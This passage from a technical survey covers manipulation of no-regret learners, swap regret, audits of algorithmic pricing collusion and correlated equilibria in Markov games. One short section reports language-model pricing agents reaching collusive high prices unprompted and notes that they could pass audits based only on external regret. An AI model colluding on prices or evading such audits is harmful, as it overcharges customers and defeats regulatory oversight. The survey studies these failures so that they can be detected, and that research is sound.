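The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if it announces Down with probability above 1/2, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If the probability of Down is 1/2 or less, no column gives the leader more than 0 on average.

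Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action that would have earned the highest total so far. The leader plays Up for the first 500 rounds. The totals for Left, Middle and Right reach 50, −500 and 0, so the learner plays Left and the leader earns nothing. The leader then plays Down for the remaining 500 rounds. Left loses 1 per round and falls behind Right after 50 rounds. Middle gains 1 per round, but it starts from −500 and only catches up with Right in the last round. The learner therefore plays Right for 450 rounds, and the leader earns 2 in each of them. The leader earns 900 in total, or 0.9 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

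The learner's external regret is zero. The learner gained 50 from Left in the first half, lost 50 in the next 50 rounds and earned 0 from Right, for a total of 0. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −450. The leader has no external regret either, since always playing Down against the same sequence of replies would have earned the same 900. The record of play is thus an exact CCE, in which the leader earns far more than it could by committing. However, the learner's swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in every round in which the learner played Right.

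Exponential weights shifts probability gradually from one action to the next, so the numbers differ somewhat. Deng and colleagues proved that the leader still earns close to 1 per round against any mean-based learner when T is large and the small payoff in the corner shrinks suitably.

### Why low swap regret caps the leader's gain

A learner with low swap regret avoids this problem because it judges each action only by the rounds in which it played that action. In the example, when it first switches to Right, it has no earlier rounds of Right to count. From then on Middle earns 1 per round and Right earns 0, so the learner switches to Middle almost at once and the leader gets −2.

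The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Let αᵇ be the leader's frequencies of play in the rounds where the learner played b. If the learner has no swap regret, b is a best reply to αᵇ, so the leader could have announced αᵇ and received b in return. Its average payoff in those rounds is therefore at most its Stackelberg value. This is true for every b, and so for the average over all rounds. Having no external regret only ensures that the learner did at least as well across all rounds as any fixed reply to the leader's overall frequencies, so b can still be a poor reply in the rounds where the learner chose it. If the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, and the cap on the leader's payoff applies to any no-regret learner.

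If the learner has a small positive swap regret r per round, the leader can exceed its Stackelberg value by at most C·r, where C depends on the game. Hartline shows that C can be huge, so a regret that is small relative to the learner's payoffs may still allow the leader a large gain. In his example, the leader earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns 0.01 if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner prefers Right whenever the leader plays Up with positive probability. But the learner loses only 0.01 by playing Left against Up, so an average swap regret of 0.005 allows the leader to earn 0.5 per round.

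*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. If an algorithm's swap regret grows linearly in T on some sequence of payoffs, one can use that sequence to build a game in which a leader earns more than its Stackelberg value by an amount that also grows linearly in T. So in one-shot games, a learner is safe from manipulation by any leader exactly when its swap regret is low.

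Despite the cap, low swap regret can help a leader that does not know the learner's payoffs and has to find its best commitment by trial and error. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game with M actions in which the leader can learn its Stackelberg strategy against any no-swap-regret learner in a number of rounds polynomial in M, but needs exponentially many rounds against mean-based learners.

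### Buyers with private values and larger strategy sets

Braverman and colleagues were the first to study manipulation, in a market where a seller offers one item per round to a buyer whose value for it changes from round to round. In their example, the value is 1/4 half of the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. The best fixed price brings the seller 1/4 per round on average. The buyer uses a mean-based learner that keeps separate totals for each value, and can decline or bid 1.

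The seller gives the item away for the first half of the rounds and charges 1 for it in the second half. A buyer with value 1 keeps buying throughout. With value 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per round while the item is free and then loses 1/2 per round, so the total for bidding 1 stays positive until the end. With value 1/4, the total reaches zero after two thirds of the rounds and the buyer stops. The seller earns T/6 between rounds T/2 and 2T/3, when the buyer pays at every value, and another T/6 afterwards, when the buyer pays half the time, for a total of T/3 instead of T/4. By offering more bids with well-timed free and expensive phases, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's expected total value, T/2. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

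The seller's strategy relies partly on luring buyers into bidding more than the item is worth to them. If buyers never overbid, the seller can still earn more than it would with the fixed price by starting with a minimum bid of 1/2 and lowering it to 1/4 after a third of the rounds, which earns 7T/24 in the same example. These results may matter for real auctions, since Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Bing are consistent with low regret.

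The buyer in the first scheme has regret only when its play is compared with how it plays with a lower value. With value 1/2, it ends with an average surplus of 0. If it had played as it did with value 1/4 and stopped buying after two thirds of the rounds, it would have kept an average of 1/6 per round. Braverman and colleagues therefore modify the learner so that it also has low regret against its own play with each lower value, and they prove that no seller can then earn noticeably more than the best fixed price.

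Swap regret is harder to define when a strategy is more than a single action. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues treat games in which each player's strategy is a point in a polytope (a region with flat sides and corners) and payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. This class includes two-player games with private information and games on a tree. The corners are the strategies without randomness. In a one-shot game, a mixed strategy can be written as a mix of corners in only one way, but in general there can be several ways. Suppose a buyer has two possible values and decides for each whether to bid low (0) or high (1). The strategy (1/2, 1/2) could be an even mix of (0, 0) and (1, 1), or of (0, 1) and (1, 0). A rule that replaces (0, 0) with something else changes only the first mix, so the regret depends on which mix one assumes.

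Profile swap regret depends only on the product of the two players' strategies, averaged over rounds. This average is enough to compute either player's average payoff.

1. Write the average as a weighted mix of pairs (x, y), where x is a strategy of the learner and y one of the opponent.
2. For each pair, compute how much more the learner's best reply to y would earn than x does.
3. Take the weighted average of these gaps, and choose the mix in step 1 that makes it smallest. Multiplied by T, this is the profile swap regret.

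If profile swap regret is zero, the record of play can be written as a mixture of situations in which the learner gave a best reply. Each of these gives the opponent at most its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by committing to a strategy in advance, so the whole record does too. Conversely, if an opponent can force a record whose average profile swap regret does not vanish, that record lies outside the set of such mixtures. A hyperplane then separates the record from the set and defines payoffs under which the opponent earns more from this record than from any commitment. Low profile swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation, which settles a question left open in 2022.

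Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also give efficient algorithms whose profile swap regret grows only like √T. Computing the profile swap regret of a given record, however, is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The equivalence also assumes that the learner sees the opponent's strategies. A learner that sees only what each of its own strategies would have earned must control a stronger quantity, polytope swap regret, which is defined by splitting the learner's strategy separately in each round.

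### Prices above the competitive level

A leader can gain without the learner losing. Two competing sellers, for example, both earn more if both charge more, at their customers' expense. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, take the correlated equilibria of a single round of price competition as the competitive benchmark. They construct a market with two sellers and unchanging demand in which neither seller has private information about the buyers. One seller sets its prices with a mean-based algorithm, and the other steers that algorithm. In a constant share of the rounds both charge more than the competitive level, and both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. Yet the average external regret of both sellers vanishes, so a regulator who checked only external regret would pass them both.

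Most experiments on pricing algorithms use a different method, Q-learning, which estimates the long-run payoff of each action from experience and has no general regret guarantee. Hartline's review distinguishes two ways in which it leads to high prices. Programs that remember the previous round can learn to punish price cuts. Programs without memory can reach high prices by mistake, because they treat the market as fixed while their competitor is also learning. In a comparison by Asker and others, prices were competitive when sellers learned what every price would have earned, and too high when they learned only about the price they had charged.

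The seller that is steered into high prices in the construction by Hartline and colleagues has little reason to object. More generally, high swap regret does not always leave a learner worse off than low swap regret would. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal and that follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms, which include exponential weights, are not. But they also cite a 2024 result that some Pareto-optimal algorithms have swap regret proportional to T. Replacing one of these with a no-swap-regret algorithm would therefore help the learner against some opponents and hurt it against others. For every algorithm with high swap regret, there is at least one opponent against whom the learner would do strictly better with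 low swap regret, so the choice depends on which opponents it expects to meet. This comparison leaves out the customers' interests.

### Auditing sellers for swap regret

In many countries, including the United States, competition law requires evidence of communication or an agreement before it treats high prices as collusion, so programs that reach such prices independently break no rule. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), by Hartline, Long and Zhang, proposes testing each seller's own data instead. A seller passes if its swap regret, which the paper calls "calibrated regret", is low. A seller can meet this standard whatever its competitors do, and the auditor does not need to see the seller's code.

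For each round, the auditor receives the posted price, the resulting sales and the probabilities from which the algorithm drew the price. Sales at other prices are unknown, so the auditor estimates demand at each price by dividing the observed sales by the probability of posting that price, and records 0 in rounds when the seller posts a different one. For example, if a seller posts a price with probability 0.1 and sells to half the customers, the auditor records a demand of 0.5/0.1 = 5 for that price. These estimates are correct on average. The auditor does not know the seller's costs either, so it passes the seller if the seller's regret is low for at least one cost within a plausible range.

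The audit needs a lot of data. According to Hartline's review, the number of rounds needed to distinguish a regret of at most r from one above 2r is proportional to (k·p/(α·r))²·log(k/δ), where k is the number of price levels, p is the highest price, α is the smallest probability of posting any price, and δ is the probability of error. With ten price levels, a highest price of 1, α = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the squared factor alone is 400 million. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

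The first version of the test also required sellers to post every price occasionally, which excludes a seller who never charges 3.00 instead of 2.99. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices the seller never posts, it assumes the demand that makes the regret largest while still fitting the data, and the seller passes if regret is low even under this assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, who can always collect more data by trying more prices.

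The audit still has three weaknesses. First, a seller can pass by appearing to have higher costs than it does, because a price that is too high for a cost of 1 may be right for a cost of 2. In simulations with Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices, the audit found high regret when the range of plausible costs was narrow and low regret when it was wide. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market. Second, the audit evaluates one run of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if it ends up using the competitive one. Third, a seller whose program is just bad at setting prices also fails, although Hartline and colleagues see little business reason to use such a program.

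Requiring low swap regret of only one seller would not guarantee competitive prices. In a separate 2024 result by Arunachaleswaran and others, a seller leads a no-swap-regret competitor to prices above the competitive level. The Stackelberg cap permits this, since a seller who commits to a high price can earn more than in any equilibrium of the one-round game. But the leading seller then has high swap regret and fails the audit. If both sellers have vanishing swap regret, their record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, and prices have to be competitive.

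### Language-model agents

The same distinction affects what one can conclude from experiments with agents built on large language models. In a 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, mentioned in Hartline's review, such agents set high prices without being told to collude. If two agents keep earning more than any correlated equilibrium of the one-round game allows, at least one of them must have positive swap regret. Their external regret could be anything, including zero for both, as in the market constructed by Hartline and colleagues. Agents that overcharge their customers could therefore pass a test that measures only external regret.

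Swap regret is harder to measure or control when the actions are texts, because the number of possible messages N is enormous. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) study this case theoretically in *The Hidden Game Problem*. They assume there is a small, unknown set of r strategies, such as the grammatical and relevant arguments in a debate, that each earn more than every strategy outside the set, whatever the opponent does. Their first algorithm starts with one strategy and repeatedly adds the best replacement for each strategy it already uses. Every added strategy belongs to the set, so the algorithm never has to search all N messages.

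A combined version guarantees external regret of order √(T log N) in every game. If a good set exists, it also guarantees swap regret of order √(T r³ log r). With r = 10, the average swap regret falls to about 0.1 after about 230,000 rounds, ignoring constants, no matter how large N is. The method needs a subroutine that finds the best strategy against a slightly perturbed record of past play, which is a demanding assumption when the strategies are texts.

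## What does a conditional deviation mean when a game has states and several steps?

In a Markov game, an unconditional deviation is a whole policy that can react to the state and to everything earlier in the episode, but not to the player's recommendations. A conditional deviation can also react to the recommendations, so what it can do depends on when they arrive. A player might receive each recommendation on reaching the state it applies to, or all of them before the first move. Fewer joint policies are equilibria if players see all their recommendations in advance.

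### Best responses and strategy modifications

The usual definitions come from work on V-learning, a family of algorithms in which each player learns from its own actions and rewards. In *V-Learning*, a random value ω is drawn before each episode. Each player's policy maps ω, the history and the current state to an action, which is the player's recommendation. If all players use the same ω, their actions can be correlated with one another and across steps. If each player uses a separate, independent part of ω, the players are not correlated, and their joint policy is called a "product policy".

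Let Vᵢ(π) be player i's value under the joint policy π, and π₋ᵢ the part that the other players follow. A best response is a policy that earns player i the most against π₋ᵢ, among all policies that do not use the others' randomness. The joint policy is an ε-CCE if

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) + ε for every player i and every policy πᵢ′ that does not use ω.

A strategy modification φ is a rule that takes the history, the current state and the recommended action, and returns the action to play instead. Player i still works out each recommendation from ω, but then passes it through φ. Writing φ∘πᵢ for the result, the joint policy is an ε-CE if

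Vᵢ(φ∘πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) + ε for every player i and every φ.

Song, Mei and Bai (2022) use the same kind of rule in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*. The history lists the actions that players took, not the ones the mediator recommended, so a player who overrides a recommendation at step 1 cannot use that recommendation at step 2.

The best strategy modification always earns at least as much as the best response, since a modification need not depend on the recommendation. Under a product policy, the two earn the same.

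A best response cannot use ω, but it can learn about ω from the other players' actions. Take the earlier three-action game, in which A gives payoffs of 2, 0 and 1 against A, B and C, B gives 0, 2 and 0, and C gives 1, −1 and 0. Suppose the players play it three times in an episode, and the mediator draws "both A", "both B" or "both C" with equal probability once, for all three steps. Obeying earns 4/3 per step on average, or 4 in total. A player who ignores the recommendations and plays A at the first step earns 1 on average, but then knows the other player's action for the remaining steps. The best reply earns 2, 2 or 1 depending on that action, an average of 5/3 per step, so the total is 1 + 5/3 + 5/3 = 13/3. This is more than 4, so the joint policy is not a CCE, although the same draw is a CCE of the one-shot game. If the mediator draws afresh at every step, past actions give no information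 about later ones, a best response earns only 3, and the joint policy is a CCE.

### When a player learns its recommendations

The CCE condition covers players who know nothing of their recommendations except what they can infer from play. The CE condition of the V-learning papers also covers players who hear each recommendation on reaching a state and can still override it. A normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) goes further and covers players who know their whole recommended policy in advance. The mediator draws one deterministic policy per player and shows each player theirs before the episode starts. A deviation is then a rule ψ that replaces one whole policy with another, and the condition is the one-shot CE condition with every policy counted as a single action:

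E[Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[Vᵢ(ψ(πᵢ), π₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every rule ψ.

A player who has read the whole policy can still act like one who hears each recommendation on arrival, so every NFCE is a CE, just as every CE is a CCE. In the earlier example, the number of deviations grows from 2^50 fixed policies for CCE to 4^50 = 2^100 rules that replace recommendations on arrival for CE, and to (2^50)^(2^50) rules that replace whole policies for NFCE.

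*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traffic coordinator that sends autonomous vehicles complete routing policies before departure. Each vehicle can inspect its policy, so the coordinator needs an NFCE to ensure that no vehicle has a reason to deviate. If the coordinator instead sends each instruction at the junction where it applies, a CE is enough.

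Software agents, like the vehicles that read ahead, may be able to see more of their plans than the CE definition assumes. V-learning's agents correlate their play by sharing a random seed at the start of an episode. An agent could use the seed to work out much of its own plan in advance, and the CE guarantee does not cover deviations based on that knowledge.

### Two games with an option to stop

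Two small examples show how much the timing matters. In both, player 1 first chooses whether to stop or to enter a one-shot game with player 2. Stopping ends the episode and gives player 1 a payoff of 5/4. Player 2 makes no decisions before the one-shot game, and the mediator always recommends that player 1 enter it.

In one example, the game after the choice is the three-action game, and the mediator recommends "both A", "both B" or "both C" with probability 1/3 each. The other example, from Anagnostides and colleagues, uses "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. The mediator recommends "both Bach" or "both Stravinsky" with probability 1/2 each.

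The table gives player 1's average payoff.

| Player 1 | Three-action game | Bach or Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| obeys | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| deviates without using recommendations | 5/4 | 5/4 |
| can override each recommendation on arrival | 5/3 | 3/2 (by obeying) |
| knows the whole policy in advance | 7/4 | 13/8 |

In the three-action game, stopping yields 5/4 and entering to play A every time yields 1. Both are less than the 4/3 from following the joint policy, and player 2 is in the same position as in the one-shot game, so the joint policy is a CCE. It is not a CE, because if player 1 is told to play C after entering, it can no longer stop but can still switch to A, which gains 1/3 on average, as in the one-shot game. If player 1 sees C in its plan before entering, it can stop and get 5/4 instead of entering and getting 1 with A, which raises the average from 5/3 to 7/4.

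Once the players reach Bach or Stravinsky, neither gains by deviating. A player who is recommended either composer knows that the other player is going to the same concert, so switching would give a payoff of 0. At the first step, the recommendation is always "enter", so it carries no information, and stopping would lower the average payoff from 3/2 to 5/4. The joint policy is therefore a CE.

But if player 1 has read the whole policy, it knows before the first move whether entering will give it 2 or 1. It then enters if the policy recommends Bach and stops if it recommends Stravinsky. This earns (2 + 5/4)/2 = 13/8 on average, 1/8 more than obeying, so the joint policy is not an NFCE. The same is true for any stopping payoff x between 1 and 3/2, where reading ahead gains (x − 1)/2. If stopping gives player 2 nothing, this deviation lowers player 2's average from 3/2 to 1/2.

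### Why backward induction fails for whole policies

Backward induction is the natural way to build an equilibrium of a game with several steps. It starts at the last step, finds an equilibrium of the one-shot game at each state, and records each player's expected payoff as that player's value for the state. It then moves back a step, adds the expected value of the next state to the rewards, and solves again. The multiplayer algorithm in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) does this on an estimate of the game, and can use a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE at each state.

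The method is sound for CE if the mediator draws recommendations separately at each state and players hear them only on arrival. A player deciding at one step then knows nothing about its next recommendation, so the average payoff is the right value for the next state. If no replacement raises a player's payoff at any state, no combination of replacements does either.

The average is the wrong value for a player who has read the whole policy. Entering Bach or Stravinsky is worth 2 to player 1 under one plan and 1 under the other, but backward induction assigns it 3/2 under both. Since 3/2 is more than the 5/4 from staying out, backward induction selects entering every time. This mistake is at the first step; the one-shot equilibrium at the second step is a CE.

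Tests that check one decision at a time can miss the same deviation. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, describes a learning method that estimates whether an agent would gain by changing its current action and following the joint policy afterwards. If the method estimates the value of "enter" as the average, 3/2, stopping looks unprofitable. Small gains can also add up, even for players who hear recommendations on arrival. A player who can gain up to ε at each of H steps may gain up to Hε over the episode.

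Anagnostides and colleagues make backward induction work by using a stricter equilibrium at each state, the constant-expectation CE. In this equilibrium, a player who obeys has the same expected payoff whichever action the mediator recommends, so seeing a later state's recommendation early tells the player nothing about that state's value. The mediator must also draw the recommendations at different states independently. Otherwise, a player could use its recommendation at one state to infer what the others will do at another.

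Every Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game meets the stricter condition, so a suitable equilibrium always exists. The even mix of Bach and Stravinsky does not meet it, because player 1 expects 2 after one recommendation and 1 after the other. Player 1 gets at most 1 from Stravinsky, so any constant-expectation CE that sometimes recommends Stravinsky to player 1 gives player 1 at most 1 overall. Player 1 would then do better by stopping for 5/4. The only other constant-expectation CE always recommends Bach to both players. The repaired method therefore cannot produce the fair even mix, which gives each player 3/2.

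It finds an approximate NFCE of a Markov game in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed. For games on a tree, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows that the problem is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game.

### Markov and history-dependent deviations

Many papers allow only Markov deviations, which choose an action based only on the current state and step. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) uses a small game to show how much this restriction can leave out. The game has one state and two steps, and both players choose between actions 1 and 2. Player 1 receives 1/2 at the first step if player 2 plays 1, and 1/2 at the second step if the two actions match. Player 2 tosses a fair coin to choose its first action and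 repeats that action at the second step.

Every Markov policy of player 1 matches half the time at the second step, so its value is 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. If player 1 remembers the first reward, it knows player 2's next action and always matches at the second step, for a value of 1/2 × (1/2 + 1) = 3/4. If player 2's rewards are all zero, player 2's policy and any Markov policy of player 1 form an exact equilibrium against Markov deviations, yet player 1 could raise its value from 1/2 to 3/4 by remembering the first reward.

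The distinction disappears when the other players' joint policy is Markov. As *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) notes, the deviating player then faces a single-agent decision problem in which the current state contains all the relevant information, so some Markov policy is a best response.

Learning rarely leads to this case. The record of play is a mixture of the policies from many episodes, and the mixture is usually not Markov even if each policy is. A player who faces the mixture can infer from the first few steps which episode's policies the others are replaying, and respond to those. In the three-step version of the three-action game, the deviating player likewise infers the mediator's draw from the other player's first action.

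A regret bound is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which deviations it covers. Foster and colleagues discuss a 2022 algorithm by Erez and others. When all players use it, each player's regret against any fixed Markov policy is at most on the order of T^(3/4) over T episodes. In the coin-toss game, a learner that earned 1/2 in every episode would have zero regret by this measure. In contrast, the guarantee for V-learning's joint policy also covers history-dependent deviations.

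Widening the class can increase regret. DORIS, another algorithm that Foster and colleagues discuss, takes the class as an input, and its regret grows with the square root of T times the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. With 10 states, 5 steps and 2 actions, this logarithm is about 35 for deterministic Markov policies and more than 160,000 for deterministic history-dependent ones.

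### Other differences between definitions

Strategy modifications vary in the same way. *A Sharp Analysis* uses rules that depend only on the state, the step and the recommended action. These rules are enough there because its joint policies make a fresh draw at each state, so the past is uninformative. V-learning's joint policies carry information from one step to the next, so its modifications must also depend on the history. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) defines modifications as linear maps on a player's action probabilities. Such a map replaces each recommended action with a random choice of actions, which never does better than the best deterministic replacement.

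Papers also differ on where the condition must hold. In *A Sharp Analysis*, an exact equilibrium must satisfy it at every state and step, but an approximate one only at the start of the episode. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026), which deals with policies that stay the same over time, calls the first requirement "perfect" and the second "non-perfect".

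The stopping game shows the difference. Suppose the mediator tells player 1 to stop and, if player 1 enters anyway, recommends Bach to player 1 and Stravinsky to player 2. At the start of the game, neither player can gain by planning to deviate. Player 1 would get 1 by entering and playing Stravinsky, less than the 5/4 it gets by stopping, and player 2's choice doesn't affect the payoffs because player 1 stops. But if player 1 has already entered, it would gain 1 by switching from Bach to Stravinsky.

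The last difference is what happens to a player who disobeys. Under a strategy modification, the player keeps receiving recommendations. Under extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), the on-arrival concept for games on a tree, a player who disobeys receives no more recommendations, while the others continue to receive theirs, according to *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026). *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) explains that EFCE differs from NFCE mainly in the timing of the recommendations.

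Losing the later recommendations can make a deviation unprofitable. Suppose player 1 first chooses left, for a reward of 0, or right, for a reward of 1/4, and the players then go on to Bach or Stravinsky either way, with the same even mix. The mediator recommends left, and obeying throughout gives player 1 an average of 3/2. Under the Markov-game definition, player 1 can choose right and still follow the later recommendation, for an average of 1/4 + 3/2, so the joint policy is not a CE. Under the EFCE definition, player 1 would have to choose a concert without a recommendation after choosing right. Its best option is always Bach, which gives 1 on average, for a total of 5/4. That is less than 3/2, so the same joint policy is an EFCE.

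Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) make such choices explicit in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*. They specify an equilibrium concept by giving each player a set of allowed deviations and a "switching function" that gives the joint policy resulting from each deviation. For CCE, they add the option of not deviating, so the measured gain, unlike external regret, is never negative.

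## How much more does it cost to control conditional deviations in a repeated one-shot game?

A player with N actions has N unconditional deviations and N^N conditional ones, and the number of rounds classical methods need to control a set of deviations grows with the logarithm of its size. Peng and Rubinstein mention a simple method that treats every replacement rule as an option and runs an external-regret learner over the rules. Exponential weights over N options needs about log N/ε² rounds to bring the average regret down to ε (natural logarithm, constants left out). Over N^N options it needs log(N^N)/ε² = N log N/ε² rounds. For N = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 460 rounds for external regret and about 46,000 for swap regret.

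### When the learner sees every payoff

The Blum–Mansour method, which runs one copy of an external-regret learner per action, also takes about N log N/ε² rounds, but without keeping N^N weights. Suppose copy a accounts for Tₐ of the T rounds. Its regret is at most of order √(Tₐ log N). The sum of these bounds is largest when each copy has T/N rounds, which gives a total of order N·√((T/N) log N) = √(TN log N). In the example, each of the 100 copies needs its own 460 rounds.

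These counts hold even if an opponent picks the payoffs to hurt the learner. Players who all run the same well-chosen algorithm can do better, because their opponents' behaviour then changes smoothly. Peng and Rubinstein cite two 2022 results in which the average swap regret for such players falls like N/T, up to logarithmic factors. That suggests the example would need roughly N/ε = 1,000 rounds, a number that still grows in proportion to N.

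The larger regret bound also applies only to complicated rules. *Sparsity-Based Interpolation of External, Internal and Swap Regret* (Lu and Sun, 2025) gives a single algorithm whose regret depends on the rule it is compared against. Against a rule that sends every action to the same replacement, the regret is of order √(T log N), the best possible for external regret. Against a rule that changes only one action, it is about √T, and it reaches about √(TN) only in the worst case. A learner that runs this algorithm therefore does not have to choose in advance between a small bound on external regret and a larger bound on swap regret.

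### Ito's lower bound and the learners it binds

Ito (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret*, proved that no learner can improve on a swap regret of √(TN log N) by more than a constant factor if it has to play one action per round in an environment that reacts to its past actions. Ito used an environment that Blum and Mansour had designed, in which half of the actions give a reward of 0 or 1 by a fresh coin toss in every round, and the other half always give 1/2. Once the learner has played an action 8T/N times, that action gives 0 for the rest of the game. The learner therefore has to spread its play over many actions or lose a lot of reward.

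Suppose the learner played an action in n rounds, and coin tosses set the payoffs of the alternatives in those rounds. The luckiest of about N/2 alternatives then beat the average by roughly √(n log N). With about T/N rounds for each of the N actions, these margins add up to √(TN log N). Blum and Mansour had proved a lower bound of only √(TN), because the lucky alternatives might be among the actions that no longer give a payoff. Ito showed that this rarely happens.

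The theorem holds when the number of actions N is at least 2^64 and the number of rounds T is between 4N log N and N^1.5/(256 log N). It describes how the regret grows for huge N but gives no bound for N = 100. Ito conjectured that the upper limit on T is unnecessary.

Much of this regret is sampling noise, which disappears if one computes regret from the learner's probabilities instead of its draws. Suppose that for 46,000 rounds a learner picks uniformly among 100 actions whose payoffs are coin tosses. It plays each action in about 460 rounds, and the luckiest alternative in those rounds beats the average by a total of about 27, so the swap regret is about 0.06 per round. With probabilities, every action has weight 1/100 in every round, so the same replacement is best for all of them. It beats the average by about 270 over all the rounds, or 0.006 per round.

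Ito's bound does not rule out reaching a correlated equilibrium in fewer than N log N/ε² rounds, because the step from low regret to equilibrium uses players' probability distributions over actions. Blum and Mansour had asked whether a learner that plays such distributions could do this, and the question stayed open until 2023.

### When the learner sees only its own payoff

A bandit learner sees only the payoff of the action it played, so controlling external regret takes N/ε² rounds, or 10,000 in the example, instead of log N/ε². Controlling swap regret takes even more rounds, though three successive methods reduced the number.

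| Method | Rounds for average swap regret ε | N = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mansour | N³ log N/ε² | 460 million |
| Stoltz (2005), with computation exponential in N | N² log N/ε² | 4.6 million |
| Ito, with efficient computation | N²/ε² | 1 million |

Ito's method also runs one copy per action, but after each round only the copy that chose the action receives the feedback. If each copy gets T/N rounds, its external regret is of order √(N·T/N) = √T, so the N copies together have regret of order N√T. Other papers, including one by Dagan and colleagues, give the best upper bound as N² log N/ε², but Ito's theorem does not need the log N factor.

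The best lower bound is still Ito's N log N/ε², or 46,000 rounds in the example, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of almost N. This gap appears to be open for small ε. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, February 2026) compares methods and still lists Ito's N√T for problems without special structure. The only newer entry in its comparison is a bound by Dagan and colleagues, which helps only at coarse accuracy.

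### Learners restarted at several time scales

Dagan et al. and Peng and Rubinstein independently discovered the method behind that bound in 2023. The method uses the fact that if a learner never changes its probabilities, no replacement rule can earn more than the best single action, so its swap regret is no higher than its external regret. Such a learner cannot adapt, however, so the method averages several learners that change at different speeds.

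Choose a number of levels d and a number of updates M, and play T = M^d rounds.

1. The learner at level 1 runs through all T rounds. It keeps its probabilities fixed for T/M rounds at a time and then updates them using the average payoffs from that block.
2. The learner at level 2 starts afresh every T/M rounds and updates every T/M² rounds. Each further level divides both lengths by M again, until the learner at level d updates in every round and starts afresh every M rounds.
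3. In each round, the combined learner plays the plain average of the d learners' probabilities.

For example, with M = 10 and d = 3, there are 1,000 rounds. Level 1 updates every 100 rounds, level 2 updates every 10 rounds and restarts every 100, and level 3 updates every round and restarts every 10.

To see why this works, let Bᵢ be the average payoff from playing the best fixed action separately in each block of T/Mⁱ rounds. B₀ then belongs to the best single action over the whole game, and B_d to the best action in every single round. The learner at level i restarts every T/M^(i−1) rounds, so it earns at least Bᵢ₋₁ − r, where r is its average external regret over M updates. Its probabilities stay fixed within each block of T/Mⁱ rounds, so no replacement rule could raise its payoff above Bᵢ. Its swap regret is therefore at most Bᵢ − Bᵢ₋₁ + r. When one averages over the levels, all the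 intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

r + (B_d − B₀)/d ≤ r + 1/d.

The number of actions N affects the bound only through r. With exponential weights at every level, r falls to ε/2 once M is of order log N/ε², and d = 2/ε levels keep the rest of the regret to ε/2. Peng and Rubinstein's version needs (16 log N/ε²)^(2/ε) rounds. The table's last column includes their constants, while the other two counts ignore constants.

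| N | ε | External regret | Swap regret, one copy per action | Swap regret, several time scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 460 | 46,000 | 2 × 10^77 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 18 | 1,800 | 8 × 10^9 |
| 10^12 | 0.5 | 110 | 1 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^13 |
| 10^24 | 0.5 | 220 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^14 |

With 100 actions and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, the method is impractical. Ignoring constants, it would take 460^10, or about 4 × 10^26, rounds, roughly as many as a computer playing a billion rounds per second would have completed since the Big Bang. Dagan and colleagues state that the method beats older ones when ε is much larger than log log N/log N, where N is the number of actions. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants in both round counts, N has to exceed about 10^35.

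No program can store a weight for each of 10^35 actions, so at that accuracy the method can only be useful where the actions have a structure that an external-regret learner can exploit, as plans in tree games do. The method does not use the number of actions, so it also covers infinite sets, such as all parameter settings of a neural network, if some learner achieves low external regret on them. Dagan and colleagues conclude that any game in which all players have such learners has approximate correlated equilibria. This had been an open question for some infinite games where external-regret learning was possible.

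At a fixed, coarse accuracy, the method's time per round is proportional to N on average, so its total time is about N, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about N³ for the Blum–Mansour method.

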